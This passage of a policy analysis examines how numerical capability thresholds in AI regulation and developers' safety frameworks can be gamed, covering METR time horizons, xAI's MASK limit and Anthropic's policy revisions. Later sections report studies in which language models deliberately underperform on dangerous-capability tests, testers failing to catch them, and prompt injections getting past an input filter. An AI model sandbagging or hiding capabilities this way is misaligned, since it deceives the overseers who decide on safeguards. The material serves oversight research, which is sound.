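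METR is the obvious body to choose the rule, since it adopted its standard rule before anyone's duties depended on it. But it relies on developers for early access to their models. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, understood the review to be about confidentiality, and could freely publish anything that relied only on information that is now public. It also says that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and that the public should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

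A better law would set the rule in advance and say what happens when the result is ambiguous. The tester could repair the flaws the model exploited and rerun those tasks. If the result still depended on how the tester scored the cheating, the safeguards could apply until the developer showed that the model was below the threshold. European law already puts the burden of proof on the provider for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Some models would get safeguards they did not need, but developers would have a reason to build models that don't cheat.

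### Which model, and how hard the tester tries

The developer can also influence which model METR tests. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the final version, a "railfree" version, and access to the model's raw written reasoning, which a reviewer can check for signs of cheating. A less cooperative company could submit an early version or one whose refusals lower its score, or it could withhold the reasoning. METR's chart labels one entry "Claude Mythos Preview (early)", though there is no sign that Anthropic chose an early version to get a lower number. A law would have to specify which version counts and whether models used only internally count.

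A developer can give an evaluator a great deal of access and still restrict what it publishes. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That may well be true, but outsiders can't check a trigger decision if the company subject to the trigger controls the evidence.

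The measured time horizon also depends on the amount of elicitation. METR first tries a model on a small set of practice tasks and picks a harness for it, which might be a simple one of METR's own or a developer's product, such as OpenAI's Codex. It then runs the model six times on each task, checks whether the token budget was large enough, and has people review any attempts that look like cheating. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks, and METR says that it has limited capacity and cannot promise to test every notable model. A developer can help METR find the best settings if it wants a high number, or leave METR to work them out alone if it wants a low one.

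METR has tried to guard against misleadingly low results. For GPT-5, it used AI to review the model's reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance and asked OpenAI to complete an "assurance checklist", according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). OpenAI's answers increased METR's confidence in its results, though the answers are reliable only if OpenAI was honest.

### Arguing about the arithmetic

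A company can also dispute the analysis without changing the model or the test. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent reanalysis, recalculated the horizons in several ways. Their doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons changed much more. METR leaves out people who attempted a task and failed, and including them raises the horizons by 28% to 47%.

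This matters little to a forecaster, who mainly needs the rate of growth, but a trigger depends on the level. After this correction, a model that METR puts at 18 hours would be at 23 to 26.5 hours, so it might or might not cross the 24-hour threshold.

Other choices lower the number. METR (2026) estimated in March 2026 that capping the length of its tasks at 8 hours would reduce 50% horizons by 10% to 15%. A developer whose model stood at 26 hours could propose the cap and bring the model down to between 22 and 23.5 hours. It could reasonably argue that the human times for long tasks are unreliable, because METR has measured them for only 5 of the 31 long tasks in the January version and the rest depend on estimates.

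Nguyen and Fithian found that the position of the threshold matters too. They estimated from the data how difficulty for AI rises with human time, instead of assuming a straight line as METR does. Difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then climbs steadily. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A threshold of 15 minutes would have been a poor choice, because a small improvement, or a small change in the statistics, could move a model across it.

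METR cautions in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that an 8-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate all jobs, and that its tasks are "cleaner" than real work. In January, METR (2026) called it "fraught" to speculate about the effects of horizons of months or years, since nobody has precisely defined the set of tasks the test samples from. Different reasonable choices of task could give quite different trends. If lawmakers set a high threshold to allow for future progress, it would fall in the range where METR trusts the measurement least.

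### Do developers train towards the test?

The evidence that developers do so is indirect. All of METR's original tasks could be scored automatically, which *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) describes as "a domain where RL works best". Reinforcement learning (RL) is easiest to apply when a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, both of which AI companies have explicitly targeted.

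This shows that developers train hard on the kind of work METR tests, but not that anyone has trained on METR's tasks or close copies of them. METR keeps some of its tasks private and will run them only through services that do not retain the data, which makes direct copying harder.

Weaker results on real work do not by themselves show that developers trained towards METR's tests. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates from the companies' own data that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolations from METR's tests give figures 33 and 41 times as long. Training towards the tests could cause such a gap, but so could other differences. Real tasks are often vague, depend on other people and have no automatic check, and METR's times come from people with little background in the project. Naam attributes the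 gap to the messiness of real work, not to gaming.

A developer that wanted to avoid a 24-hour trigger could exploit this gap by arguing that the law should be based on real work, where its models do much worse, while keeping the threshold at 24 hours. OpenAI's agents still fail at more than half of two-to-four-hour research tasks, so such a trigger would be a long way from firing. Realistic tasks may well be the better measure, but switching to them would require lowering the threshold.

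METR has since moved in that direction. In November 2026 it added longer and more open-ended tasks to its measurements, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying an account in MIT Technology Review, describes one task in which models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful.

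Developers will find it harder to train for tasks like this, and a model can't pass them by finding a hidden answer key. But someone has to judge the results, and if METR's judgment put a company's model over a threshold, the company would dispute it.

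## Numerical thresholds in developers' own safety frameworks

Most leading AI developers now publish a frontier safety framework, a policy on which capabilities call for which safeguards. Under such a policy, the developer chooses the threshold, tests its own models and interprets the result, so there is no second party to dispute it. The developer also pays for any safeguards and can rewrite the policy.

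Most of these frameworks define their thresholds in words. For example, a model might cross a threshold by giving meaningful help to someone building a weapon, and the company decides what counts as meaningful. A few developers have committed to numerical thresholds, either as a condition for releasing a model or as a signal to start more thorough tests.

### xAI's limit on lying

xAI (2025), the developer of the Grok models, set two numerical conditions for releasing a model in its *Risk Management Framework* of 20 August. The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, from a set that xAI had developed with the biosecurity group SecureBio. It also had to lie less than half the time on MASK, a public test of honesty under pressure.

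MASK has 1,000 questions. For each one, the tester puts the model in a situation that gives it a reason to lie, asks it separately what it believes, and compares the two answers. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) gives MASK results for two versions of the model, which the company released that November. One version reasons before answering and the other replies directly.

| What xAI measured | Limit | Grok 4 | Grok 4.1, direct | Grok 4.1, reasoning |
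|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lies on MASK | under 50% | 43% | 46% | 49% |
| Sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken suggestion) | none | 7% | 23% | 19% |

The reasoning version passed by one percentage point. With 1,000 questions, the margin of error is about plus or minus three points, so the model's true rate on questions of this kind could be on either side of the limit. If that rate were 51%, the model would still score under 50% about a quarter of the time.

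Grok 4.1's score is just under the limit, but nothing in the model card suggests that xAI tuned the model to fit. xAI writes that it trained Grok 4.1 to be honest and that the training reduced its lying, which is what a limit of this kind should encourage. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critical online post published about two weeks after the framework, reported that xAI had released another model, Grok Code Fast 1, with a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. A company adjusting its models to fit under 50% is unlikely to have released that one. xAI offered a justification, but the sentence that sets the limit makes no exception for particular kinds of model. If the post's figure is right, xAI could release a model that exceeded the limit, so it had no need to game the number.

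xAI probably also knew what its models scored when it chose the limit. The model card for Grok 4 carries the same date as the framework, and Grok 4's rate of 43% left it seven points of room. A limit of 40% would have ruled out a model that xAI was already selling.

xAI's method of counting lies is also generous. It divides the number of lies by the total number of questions, including those where the model gave inconsistent answers about what it believed, which can't count as lies. Suppose a model has consistent beliefs on 800 of 1,000 questions and contradicts them on 490. Its rate is 49%, so it passes, although it lied on 61% of the questions where the test could have detected a lie. Making the model less consistent would lower the rate further without making it more honest.

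xAI ran these tests with its own system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before any conversation, and says that it uses this prompt to tell its models not to deceive people. A business that buys access to the model and writes its own instructions may get a less honest one.

The critic mainly objected that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system does enormous harm while pursuing goals its developers did not intend. xAI used the test on the grounds that a tendency to deceive may raise the risk of people losing control of a model. That is plausible, but the connection is loose. A harmless model could fail the test because it bluffs whenever a role-play calls for it, and a model that lies only when the stakes are high could easily pass.

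xAI's framework also does not specify whether its 5% limit on answering restricted questions covers prompt injections, text designed to trick the system. The closest figures in the model card are for Grok 4.1's input filter, a separate program that screens requests. It let through 3% of restricted biology requests and none of the chemistry ones, but 20% and 12% when testers added a prompt injection. Grok 4.1 might still have met the limit with prompt injections included, because the model behind the filter also refuses requests, but it would have had to refuse more than three quarters of the biology requests that got through.

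In the same model card, xAI disclosed a mistake in its earlier cards. A separate refusal test was supposed to cover six languages, but because of a settings error, xAI had evaluated only the English requests. The test set is internal, so outsiders would have had little chance of noticing the error.

### Deciding when to test again

Some frameworks use numbers only to decide when to run thorough tests, which are too expensive to repeat after every small change to a model. Anthropic once based this decision on two measures in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. According to a critic's summary in the online post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, Anthropic would run a new comprehensive assessment if six months had passed since the last one or if effective compute had grown more than fourfold.

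Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the estimated gain from better methods, so it picks up some of the progress that the legal compute thresholds miss. But only the developer knows its methods well enough to estimate that gain. Suppose a fourfold increase in effective compute triggers an assessment, and a new model uses 1.5 times as many training operations as the last one assessed. If the developer thinks its better methods are worth a factor of 2.5, effective compute has grown 3.75-fold and no assessment is due. If it thinks they are worth 2.8, the growth is 4.2-fold and an assessment is due. An outsider would struggle to show that either estimate was wrong.

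The rule did prevent Anthropic from avoiding an assessment by scaling up its models in small steps, because the company had to compare each model with the last one it had fully assessed. A threefold increase followed by a 1.5-fold increase is a 4.5-fold increase overall, which would require an assessment even though neither step would on its own.

The six-month limit covers improvements that compute doesn't measure, such as those from OpenAI's reasoning training for o1. The critic complained that Anthropic had promised to check the two conditions only "routinely", and wanted a firm commitment to a full assessment every six months. Someone writing as a member of Anthropic replied that the complaint contradicted itself, because the policy already included that commitment. There is still a small gap, because if nobody checks in the sixth month, the assessment is delayed until somebody does.

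Developers well behind the leaders must first decide when to begin thorough testing. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template policy for them. A company that adopts it runs cheap public tests and starts the full testing programme as soon as a model reaches the cut-off on any one of them. Some of the tests cover general knowledge, mathematics and programming, while others measure skills more closely related to the dangers, such as spotting mistakes in laboratory procedures. For the danger that AI will automate AI research, METR's example is LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems that researchers keep adding to.

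METR leaves the cut-offs blank for the company to fill in. As a reference, it gives the 48.8% score of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on LiveCodeBench problems from April and May 2024. The dates matter because a model may have seen older problems during training. A company that wrote "50% on LiveCodeBench" into its policy without dates could later choose the problems that gave the result it wanted.

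Developers have little reason to hold down a programming score because it helps sell their products, but this does not protect the template's tests of laboratory skills. Under the template, a company whose model crosses a cut-off must test more thoroughly, but it has to add safeguards only if those tests call for them. This fairly light consequence weakens the pressure to keep scores down, so METR can recommend cut-offs well below the scores of human experts and accept some false alarms.

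### From a score to a judgement

A quick test stops being informative once every new model passes it, a problem Anthropic has run into with biology. Its policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and required stricter ones as models became more capable. ASL-3 includes filters that block material on chemical and biological weapons. In 2023, Anthropic hoped that clear capability thresholds would also persuade other companies and governments to act when a model crossed one.

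Anthropic (2026) later conceded that the thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models know enough biology to pass most of the quick tests it can run, so it can no longer use those tests to argue that the risk is low. Passing them does not show that the risk is high either. Anthropic also supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

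Its threshold for AI research has also moved away from test scores. The "dramatic acceleration" threshold is much closer to what people worry about than the checkpoint for software tasks of two to eight hours, but it is much harder to measure because someone has to estimate how fast research would have gone without AI.

Suppose the threshold were a doubling of the pace of research due to AI, and that a company's research now runs 2.4 times as fast as before. The company has also hired people and bought chips over that period. If it attributes a 1.1-fold speed-up to the new staff and chips, AI accounts for a factor of about 2.2 and the company has crossed the threshold. If it attributes a 1.3-fold speed-up to them, AI accounts for about 1.85 and the company has not crossed it. The company could make either estimate honestly, and it holds nearly all the evidence for choosing between them.

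xAI has moved in the same direction. In its framework of December 2025, which it wrote to comply with California's new law, xAI (2025) kept both numerical limits and repeated that it planned to add more. xAI (2026) replaced that document with a new one in June. Its account of how the company decides whether a model's risks are acceptable contains neither limit, and its passage on loss of control no longer mentions MASK. The decision now reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". In some respects the new framework is more thorough. It covers manipulation as well as weapons, hacking and loss of control, and it provides for a full assessment at least once a year and a margin of safety.

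These changes have two plausible readings. The favourable one is that the numerical thresholds were no longer useful and the companies were right to stop relying on them. Every new model would now trigger a cut-off on a biology quiz, so the cut-off would not show which models need stronger protection. Companies that use judgement can consider experts' attempts to misuse a model, signs that the test was faulty, and dangers that nobody had in mind when choosing the test.

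The unfavourable reading is that the companies replaced a commitment that outsiders could check with one that they cannot. Anyone with access to a Grok model can run MASK on it and compare the result with 50%, but people outside xAI cannot check an overall judgement, because two careful people could reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence. An overall judgement also makes it easier for a company that wants to release a model on time to convince itself of a convenient answer.

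The favourable reading fits Anthropic better than xAI. Anthropic's biology tests had plainly stopped distinguishing between models, but MASK still distinguished between xAI's, with scores from 43% to the reported 71.9%. Two of the three Grok versions in the model card were within four points of the limit. MASK may have been a poor proxy for loss of control, but that was a reason to replace it with a better test, and xAI had twice said it would add thresholds.

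A company can also combine a numerical threshold with judgement. In its template, METR asks developers to publish early warning thresholds, scores below which they are confident that a model lacks a dangerous capability. A model below the thresholds needs no further argument, while a model above them gets a full assessment and a judgement. If the company can use its judgement to add safeguards but not to skip the assessment, outsiders can still check the part of the rule that matters most to them, which is whether models above the thresholds are assessed.

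### When a developer "cannot rule out" a danger

A developer can apply safeguards even when a result is ambiguous. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied the ASL-3 safeguards without having established that the model needed them. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, which is otherwise critical of the company, reports Anthropic's explanation that it could not clearly rule out the risks and was acting as a precaution.

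OpenAI has followed the same practice with hacking. In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex, as a precaution, as having "High" ability under its framework. In August it announced that it could not rule out that the unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level, and it paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. It classified Astra as Critical on 1 September. If OpenAI had waited for a definite finding, the stricter controls might have come more than three weeks later.

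This practice changes what a developer gains from an inconclusive test. With the hypothetical $3m safeguards, suppose a developer has run a cheap test that proved inconclusive, and a thorough test that would settle the matter costs $0.5m. The table shows the developer's total further cost.

| | Safeguards only if a test shows danger | Safeguards unless a test rules danger out |
|---|---|---|
| Model is safe, developer stops testing | $0 | $3m |
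| Model is safe, developer tests thoroughly | $0.5m | $0.5m |
| Model is dangerous, developer stops testing | $0 | $3m |
| Model is dangerous, developer tests thoroughly | $3.5m | $3.5m |

If safeguards apply only when a test shows danger, the developer does best to stop testing, whatever it believes about the model. A developer with a safe model saves $2.5m by testing thoroughly if safeguards apply unless a test rules danger out. Under the same rule, a developer with a dangerous model can skip the thorough test but still has to pay for the safeguards. An unsure developer should pay for the test if it thinks the model has more than a one-in-six chance of being safe.

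The developer has a reason to want a test that looks thorough and clears the model. Testers could produce one without cheating by putting little effort into elicitation, and a developer could also deliberately make its model underperform. METR's template is meant to prevent this. To rule out a capability, the developer must find a task that any model with the capability could do, then show that its own model can't do it even after the kind of effort a malicious person with full access might make. That effort includes further training on harmful tasks and connecting the model to whatever tools would help it most. A committee and an outside organisation then review the report. If they can't rule the capability out, the company has to put the safeguards in place or halt development and deployment until it can.

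No test can prove that a model will never help anyone build a weapon, so a company that took "cannot rule out" literally would apply the strictest safeguards to every model. In practice, the company decides how much doubt is acceptable, which restores some of its discretion.

A larger difficulty is that doubt about whether models are dangerous tends to grow as they improve. Once most models pass the easy tests, the company can't rule out the danger for any of them, and the safeguards become permanent. That was manageable for ASL-3, which Anthropic says it could implement alone and at reasonable cost. It would be much less so if the next level required safeguards that no company could provide.

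### Revising the policy

A company can soften a rule by reinterpreting it, without changing its text. In *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critic alleged that Anthropic's policy had set a threshold for ASL-3, and that the company's evaluation report on Claude 3 Opus then wrongly described that threshold as merely a "yellow line", Anthropic's term for an early warning that a model should cross before it becomes dangerous. The reply from Anthropic's side was that the two documents differed only in terminology. That may be true, but the terminology affects whether a reader thinks crossing the line requires new safeguards or only more tests. A company that writes both the rule and the report can settle such questions in its own favour without noticing.

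Rewriting the rule is more visible than gaming the metric. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Earlier versions required Anthropic to introduce stricter safeguards if a model passed a certain capability level, and the company treated these safeguards as requirements for training and launching new models. It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined, hoping to fill them in later.

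Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it believes the whole industry should do. The company's plans go into a Frontier Safety Roadmap with public but nonbinding goals. Anthropic will grade its own progress towards them. Every three to six months it will also publish a Risk Report describing its models' capabilities and safeguards and assessing the overall risk. The reports must address any gap between Anthropic's own measures and its recommendations for the industry. Outside experts will review them in certain circumstances, although Anthropic said its models at the time did not yet require this and that it was running trials.

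Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. The ambiguity of its capability thresholds had weakened its case that others should act. Governments had come to care more about competitiveness and growth than about safety. And a single company might be unable to provide some of the safeguards at the higher levels. Its main example of the third problem was a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

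The strongest of the three reasons for the change is that the safeguards may be out of reach, since companies will eventually break or quietly reinterpret a rule that nobody can follow. The other two are weaker. Ambiguity makes it harder to persuade other companies and governments, but it need not stop a company from protecting its own models, as Anthropic had shown with Claude Opus 4. The political climate explains why governments have not helped.

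Anthropic considered defining the higher levels so loosely that it could easily comply, and rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. That counts in its favour, since the looser definitions would have let it claim to have kept every promise. But a company that can't provide the required safeguards could also stop training more capable models until it can, and Anthropic does not discuss this option in the announcement.

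Critics focused on that omission. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Transformer published an article titled *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). The objection is that a conditional commitment matters most when it is hard to keep. Anthropic kept its commitment while the safeguards were manageable and revised it before reaching the levels at which they might not be. Someone who read the policy in 2023 as a promise to stop would have been misled about what the company would do in that situation.

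The best defence of the revision is that if one careful company pauses while its rivals carry on, dangerous models will still appear, and the company that cared most about safety will have less influence over how people build and regulate them. This may well be correct, but Anthropic could equally have made the argument in 2023, when it already had competitors, and a company can use it to justify almost any relaxation. The argument also weakens the case for relying on voluntary thresholds at all, because it implies that a company will abandon them whenever a rival does not share them.

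This revision is still easier to judge than most because Anthropic published its reasons, admitted that part of its original plan had failed, and made the change before a particular model required a decision. A company that raised a threshold after a model had crossed it would be under far more pressure to find reasons for doing so.

Under METR's template, a committee has to approve each policy change at least two weeks before it takes effect, and the company has to publish the change along with a log of earlier versions. The company could still loosen a threshold. A stronger rule would let a company tighten its policy at once but apply looser terms only to models it had not yet begun to train. This would prevent it from loosening a threshold for a model that was about to cross it.

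## Deliberately low scores and the removal of dangerous capabilities

A developer has no reason to loosen its policy if its models score below the threshold. A low score on a dangerous-capability test can mean that the developer has removed the capability, which makes the model less dangerous. It can also mean that the testers failed to draw out the capability, or that the model has it but does not show it during the test, and in either case the model is no less dangerous.

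Evaluators cannot distinguish these cases from one test result. Suppose safeguards apply to any model that scores at least 50 on a hacking test, and three models each score 40. The figures in the table are invented.

| Why the model scored 40 | Ordinary test | With better tools and instructions | After training on a few correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak elicitation | 40 | 65 | 67 |
| Hidden capability | 40 | 41 | 65 |
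| Removed capability | 40 | 41 | 44 |

A regulator who sees only the ordinary test would exempt all three models, although two of them score well above the threshold when testers try harder to elicit their capabilities. Better tools and instructions reveal capabilities that weak elicitation missed, but distinguishing a hidden capability from a removed one requires further training the model. Real results are harder to interpret, because training on correct answers also teaches a model things it did not know.

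### Weak elicitation

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Declare and Justify* that developers' safety plans assume, without saying so, that if evaluators can't get a model to do a task, the model probably lacks the capability. This is justified only if the evaluators tried hard enough, and how much effort is enough depends on how dangerous the capability is.

When the concern is criminal misuse, testers have to match the effort that criminals could make, as METR's template also requires. Testers have an advantage over criminals if they can train a version of the model that does not refuse requests while the public gets only monitored access. If the model might cause harm by itself, testers have to get close to the limit of what it can do. Barnett and Thiergart think it is unclear how anyone could currently show that testers had done this.

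Barnett and Thiergart propose legally requiring developers to publish and justify the assumptions behind their tests, with outside experts reviewing the justifications. Development would have to stop if the justifications were inadequate. The publication and review requirements would be useful even without the requirement to stop. Barnett and Thiergart believe that many of the assumptions cannot be justified today, so the full rule might halt most of the development it covered, and few legislators would vote for that.

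A developer that limits its testing to get a low score is sandbagging, even if it describes the tests accurately. To show this, an outsider would have to prove the motive, and an innocent explanation is nearly always available, such as a launch deadline.

### Testers against hidden capabilities

*AI Sandbagging* (van der Weij et al., 2024) reported that language models could deliberately perform like less capable systems. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) examined whether testers would notice. Most of the second paper's researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models.

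The researchers split into two teams. One prepared five models, three of them honest and two that sandbagged, meaning they performed below their real ability on at least one test. The organisers could restore the sandbagging models' full performance, so they could prove that the ability was still there. The other team received the five models, their scores and a weaker model it knew to be honest, and had to work out which models were sandbagging and on which tests.

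In the first phase the testers spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different instructions and examining the models' internal activity. They classified one of the five models correctly, a sandbagging model called Oak. They accused all three honest models of sandbagging and cleared the other sandbagging model, Cedar, writing that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar".

In the second phase they had another 80 hours and could also train the models. They now caught Cedar and cleared one of the honest models, but they dropped their correct suspicion of Oak. They judged two of the five models correctly, slightly below the average of 2.5 from tossing a coin for each model.

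Expectations can easily mislead testers, as happened with one of the honest models. It was a copy of the weaker reference model with inert layers added to make it look larger. Its scores were poor for its apparent size, and the testers wrongly put the chance that it was sandbagging at 95%. They may have overstated their confidence, because the rules required them to be at least 90% sure of a sandbagging model in order to win.

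In an easier practice round, the testers had caught one of two sandbagging models by reading transcripts, become moderately suspicious of the other, and accused none of the honest ones. The sandbagging models in that round made mistakes that looked deliberate. In the final round, Cedar's mistakes looked like those of a weaker model, and the testers found nothing suspicious in its answers.

### Which tests helped

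Reading transcripts helped little in the final round and sometimes did harm. The testers also had AI agents read the transcripts, and one agent wrongly accused a model of deliberately scoring low, partly because its score of 49.9% was so close to 50% that it looked calculated.

Changing the instructions did not work either. The testers expected sandbagging models to improve more than honest ones, but some honest models improved more than Cedar did, even when the added text had nothing to do with the task.

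Probes were more promising. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, in this case for signs of deception. Cedar's readings were clearly high across many tests, and no other model showed the same pattern. The testers did not trust the probes enough to act on this, partly because harmless habits, such as frequent use of double negatives, also triggered them.

The most effective method was to train each model on a single correct answer from the test in question. This restored Cedar's full performance, and an analysis after the game found that it would have done the same for Oak. The testers had run out of time to try it on the hacking test, the only one on which Oak held back. Training on a different test did little for Oak. Testers who want to find a narrowly hidden skill therefore need at least one worked example of that skill, which for a weapons test might be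 dangerous to write.

Training on one answer was better at restoring performance than at identifying which models had deliberately scored low. One honest model gained 10 points on a set of hard science questions, so the testers continued to suspect it. Oak gained about 35 points on the hacking test but had been hiding only about 13, so the training evidently also taught it something.

Regulators can set a trigger without determining who is sandbagging. They could require testers to train every model briefly on correct answers and use the resulting score. A model that isn't sandbagging might then rise from 45 to 55 and cross a threshold of 50, but this is not obviously a false alarm. If training on one example is enough to bring a model up to 55, then anyone who steals it, or downloads it from a developer that publishes its models, can do the same. The rule would be harsher on models that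 stay on their developers' servers, where customers can't train them freely, so a regulator could set a slightly higher threshold for those models.

Taylor and colleagues recommend this kind of training as a short-term precaution, but their evidence is limited. They used only ten models and one team of testers, too few to estimate an error rate, and their tests had clear right answers. They also warn that their sandbagging models may have been easier to restore than a model that underperformed for reasons of its own, since such a model might resist the training.

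### When a model expects a penalty for high scores

The models in the auditing game underperformed because researchers had trained them to. *Propensities Please* (Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues, 2026) found that the behaviour of a model given a motive depended heavily on whether it accepted that a high score would have consequences.

In one experiment, Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese model, received 20 ordinary data-analysis questions, either alone or with a note attached to each. The note presented the set as a test of dangerous abilities and stated that a model answering more than 10 questions correctly would lose some of its abilities.

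The researchers counted a question as sandbagged only if the model answered it correctly without the note and incorrectly with it, and a second AI system judged the mistake deliberate. By this measure, the model sandbagged on 43% of the questions. In many of the other cases, it suspected that the note was false and answered honestly. After the researchers trained it further on invented documents that described the test and its penalties as real, it sandbagged on 96% of the questions. Without the note, it never sandbagged, either before or after this training.

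The result held across six variants with different organisations and differently worded notes, in which sandbagging rose from 47% to 86%.

These rates show how often Kimi K2.6 followed instructions to hold back covertly on tests of dangerous abilities so that it could go on helping users, not how often models sandbag of their own accord. The training changed how often it followed those instructions by changing how seriously it took the note. The researchers had first looked for models that would hide their behaviour from overseers without such instructions, but none of the 13 open-weight models they tried, whose files anyone can download, reliably did so.

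The experiment still matters for triggers because the model kept its own score under the threshold, question by question, and could have done so without the developer's knowledge. The discussion of bunching so far has assumed that the developer decides to stay under the threshold. Models also learn about real safety policies from documents. This knowledge alone gives a model no reason to hold back, but a model would have a reason if it had a goal that it expected to lose after a high score.

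Testers can also check for deliberately low scores by setting the same tasks with and without any sign that they belong to a safety test. A large difference in scores is a warning. This check works for data analysis and perhaps for much of programming, but less well for questions about pathogens, because the subject makes it obvious that the test is about safety.

### Removing the capability

A developer can try to lower a model's score legitimately by making the model less capable of harm. It can leave the relevant material out of the training data, or use "unlearning" methods after training to try to erase particular knowledge.

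Erasing knowledge after a model has learned it may only hide it. Taylor and colleagues note that shallow unlearning could accidentally teach a model to sandbag, so a developer might sincerely report that it had removed a capability that one correct example would bring back. They did not allow any honest model to score more than five points below the public model it came from, because they knew of no reliable way to verify that a model had genuinely lost an ability.

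Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is more durable than trying to remove the knowledge from a finished model. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after filtering out text related to biological threats. The models did as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated tasks. When the researchers trained them further on biothreat-related text, the filtered models substantially resisted relearning the knowledge for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. Earlier methods that acted on a finished model had usually failed within a few dozen steps.

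At six operations per parameter per token, the longest of these attacks comes to about 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP (6 × 6.9 billion × 300 million), roughly a millionth of the European threshold of 10^25. The experiment shows that an attack using this little compute fails, which is valuable to know, but a government with a weapons programme could use far more. The government's main difficulty might be finding enough of the right text.

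Another weakness of the filtered models was that they could still use dangerous information supplied to them, for instance through a search tool. A developer that filters its training data and then sells the model with web access has removed less of the dangerous capability than its test scores suggest, unless the model also had web access during testing.

These results suggest that evaluators could distinguish hiding from removal by measuring how much training it takes to bring the ability back. An ability that returns after one training example was there all along, while one that doesn't return after 10,000 training steps can reasonably be called removed. Many cases will fall in between, so lawmakers would have to set a threshold, preferably based on how much training a likely attacker could afford.

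### Anthropic's attempts with hacking skills

A model's biological knowledge comes largely from a recognisable body of text. Its hacking ability is harder to separate from the rest of its training, because hacking draws on the same programming skill that customers pay for.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in 2026, it wrote that it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's hacking abilities during training. Anthropic did not claim in the announcement that the efforts had worked, and it included safeguards that detect and block high-risk requests. On CyberGym, which tests whether models can reproduce known software flaws, Opus 4.7 scored 73.1%, compared with 73.8% for its predecessor and 83.1% for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic had kept to a limited release.

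A drop of 0.7 points is too small to mean much by itself. But Opus 4.7 was a notably better programmer than its predecessor, so one might have expected its hacking score to rise, and a flat score could mean that the efforts had some effect. The only way to be sure would be to train an otherwise identical model without those efforts. The announcement does not indicate how well the reduction would hold up under further training.

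For Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, Anthropic took the simpler approach of withholding training aimed at hacking, as it had for Opus 4.8 (Quartz, 2026). The model's hacking ability still rose, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) attributes to general improvement. It rates the model's hacking ability above that of Opus 4.8 and below that of Mythos 5, the company's strongest model for hacking.

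In Anthropic's own test, Opus 5 found software vulnerabilities almost as often as Mythos 5 (79.4% of the time against 80%), but it turned its findings into working exploits in only 4 cases, against 13 for Mythos 5. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic presented the weaker exploit skill as deliberate. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz suspects that the model's size also contributed. His post *Claude Opus 5* also quotes the UK AI Security Institute's judgement that Opus 5 and Mythos 5 are similarly capable of attacking small, poorly defended networks once they have access.

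Leaving out a kind of training seems to have held back one dangerous skill while another nearly caught up. A trigger based on exploits would have clearly separated the two models, but one based on finding vulnerabilities would not have.

### A filter is not a removal

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, by contrast, scores low on hacking tests because filters detect requests about hacking and pass them to Opus 4.8, which answers instead. Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5 therefore performs much like Opus 4.8 on these tests. Fable 5 still has the capabilities, so the headline of Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is misleading. The article itself explains that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards.

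This is a sensible way to sell a powerful model, and Anthropic published the results for Mythos 5 as well. But a trigger based on the filtered score would be self-defeating. Fable 5's filters could put it below the threshold, in which case the law would not require them and the developer could switch them off. A trigger should therefore apply to the model without its safeguards. Developers can supply such a version, since Anthropic says it has a "helpful-only" version of Opus 5 with no safeguards, though it ran most of the tests in the system card on the finished version.

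### Compliance or avoidance

A developer that stays below a threshold by actually removing a capability is complying, whatever its motive, and the removal protects the public better than a filter that might fail.

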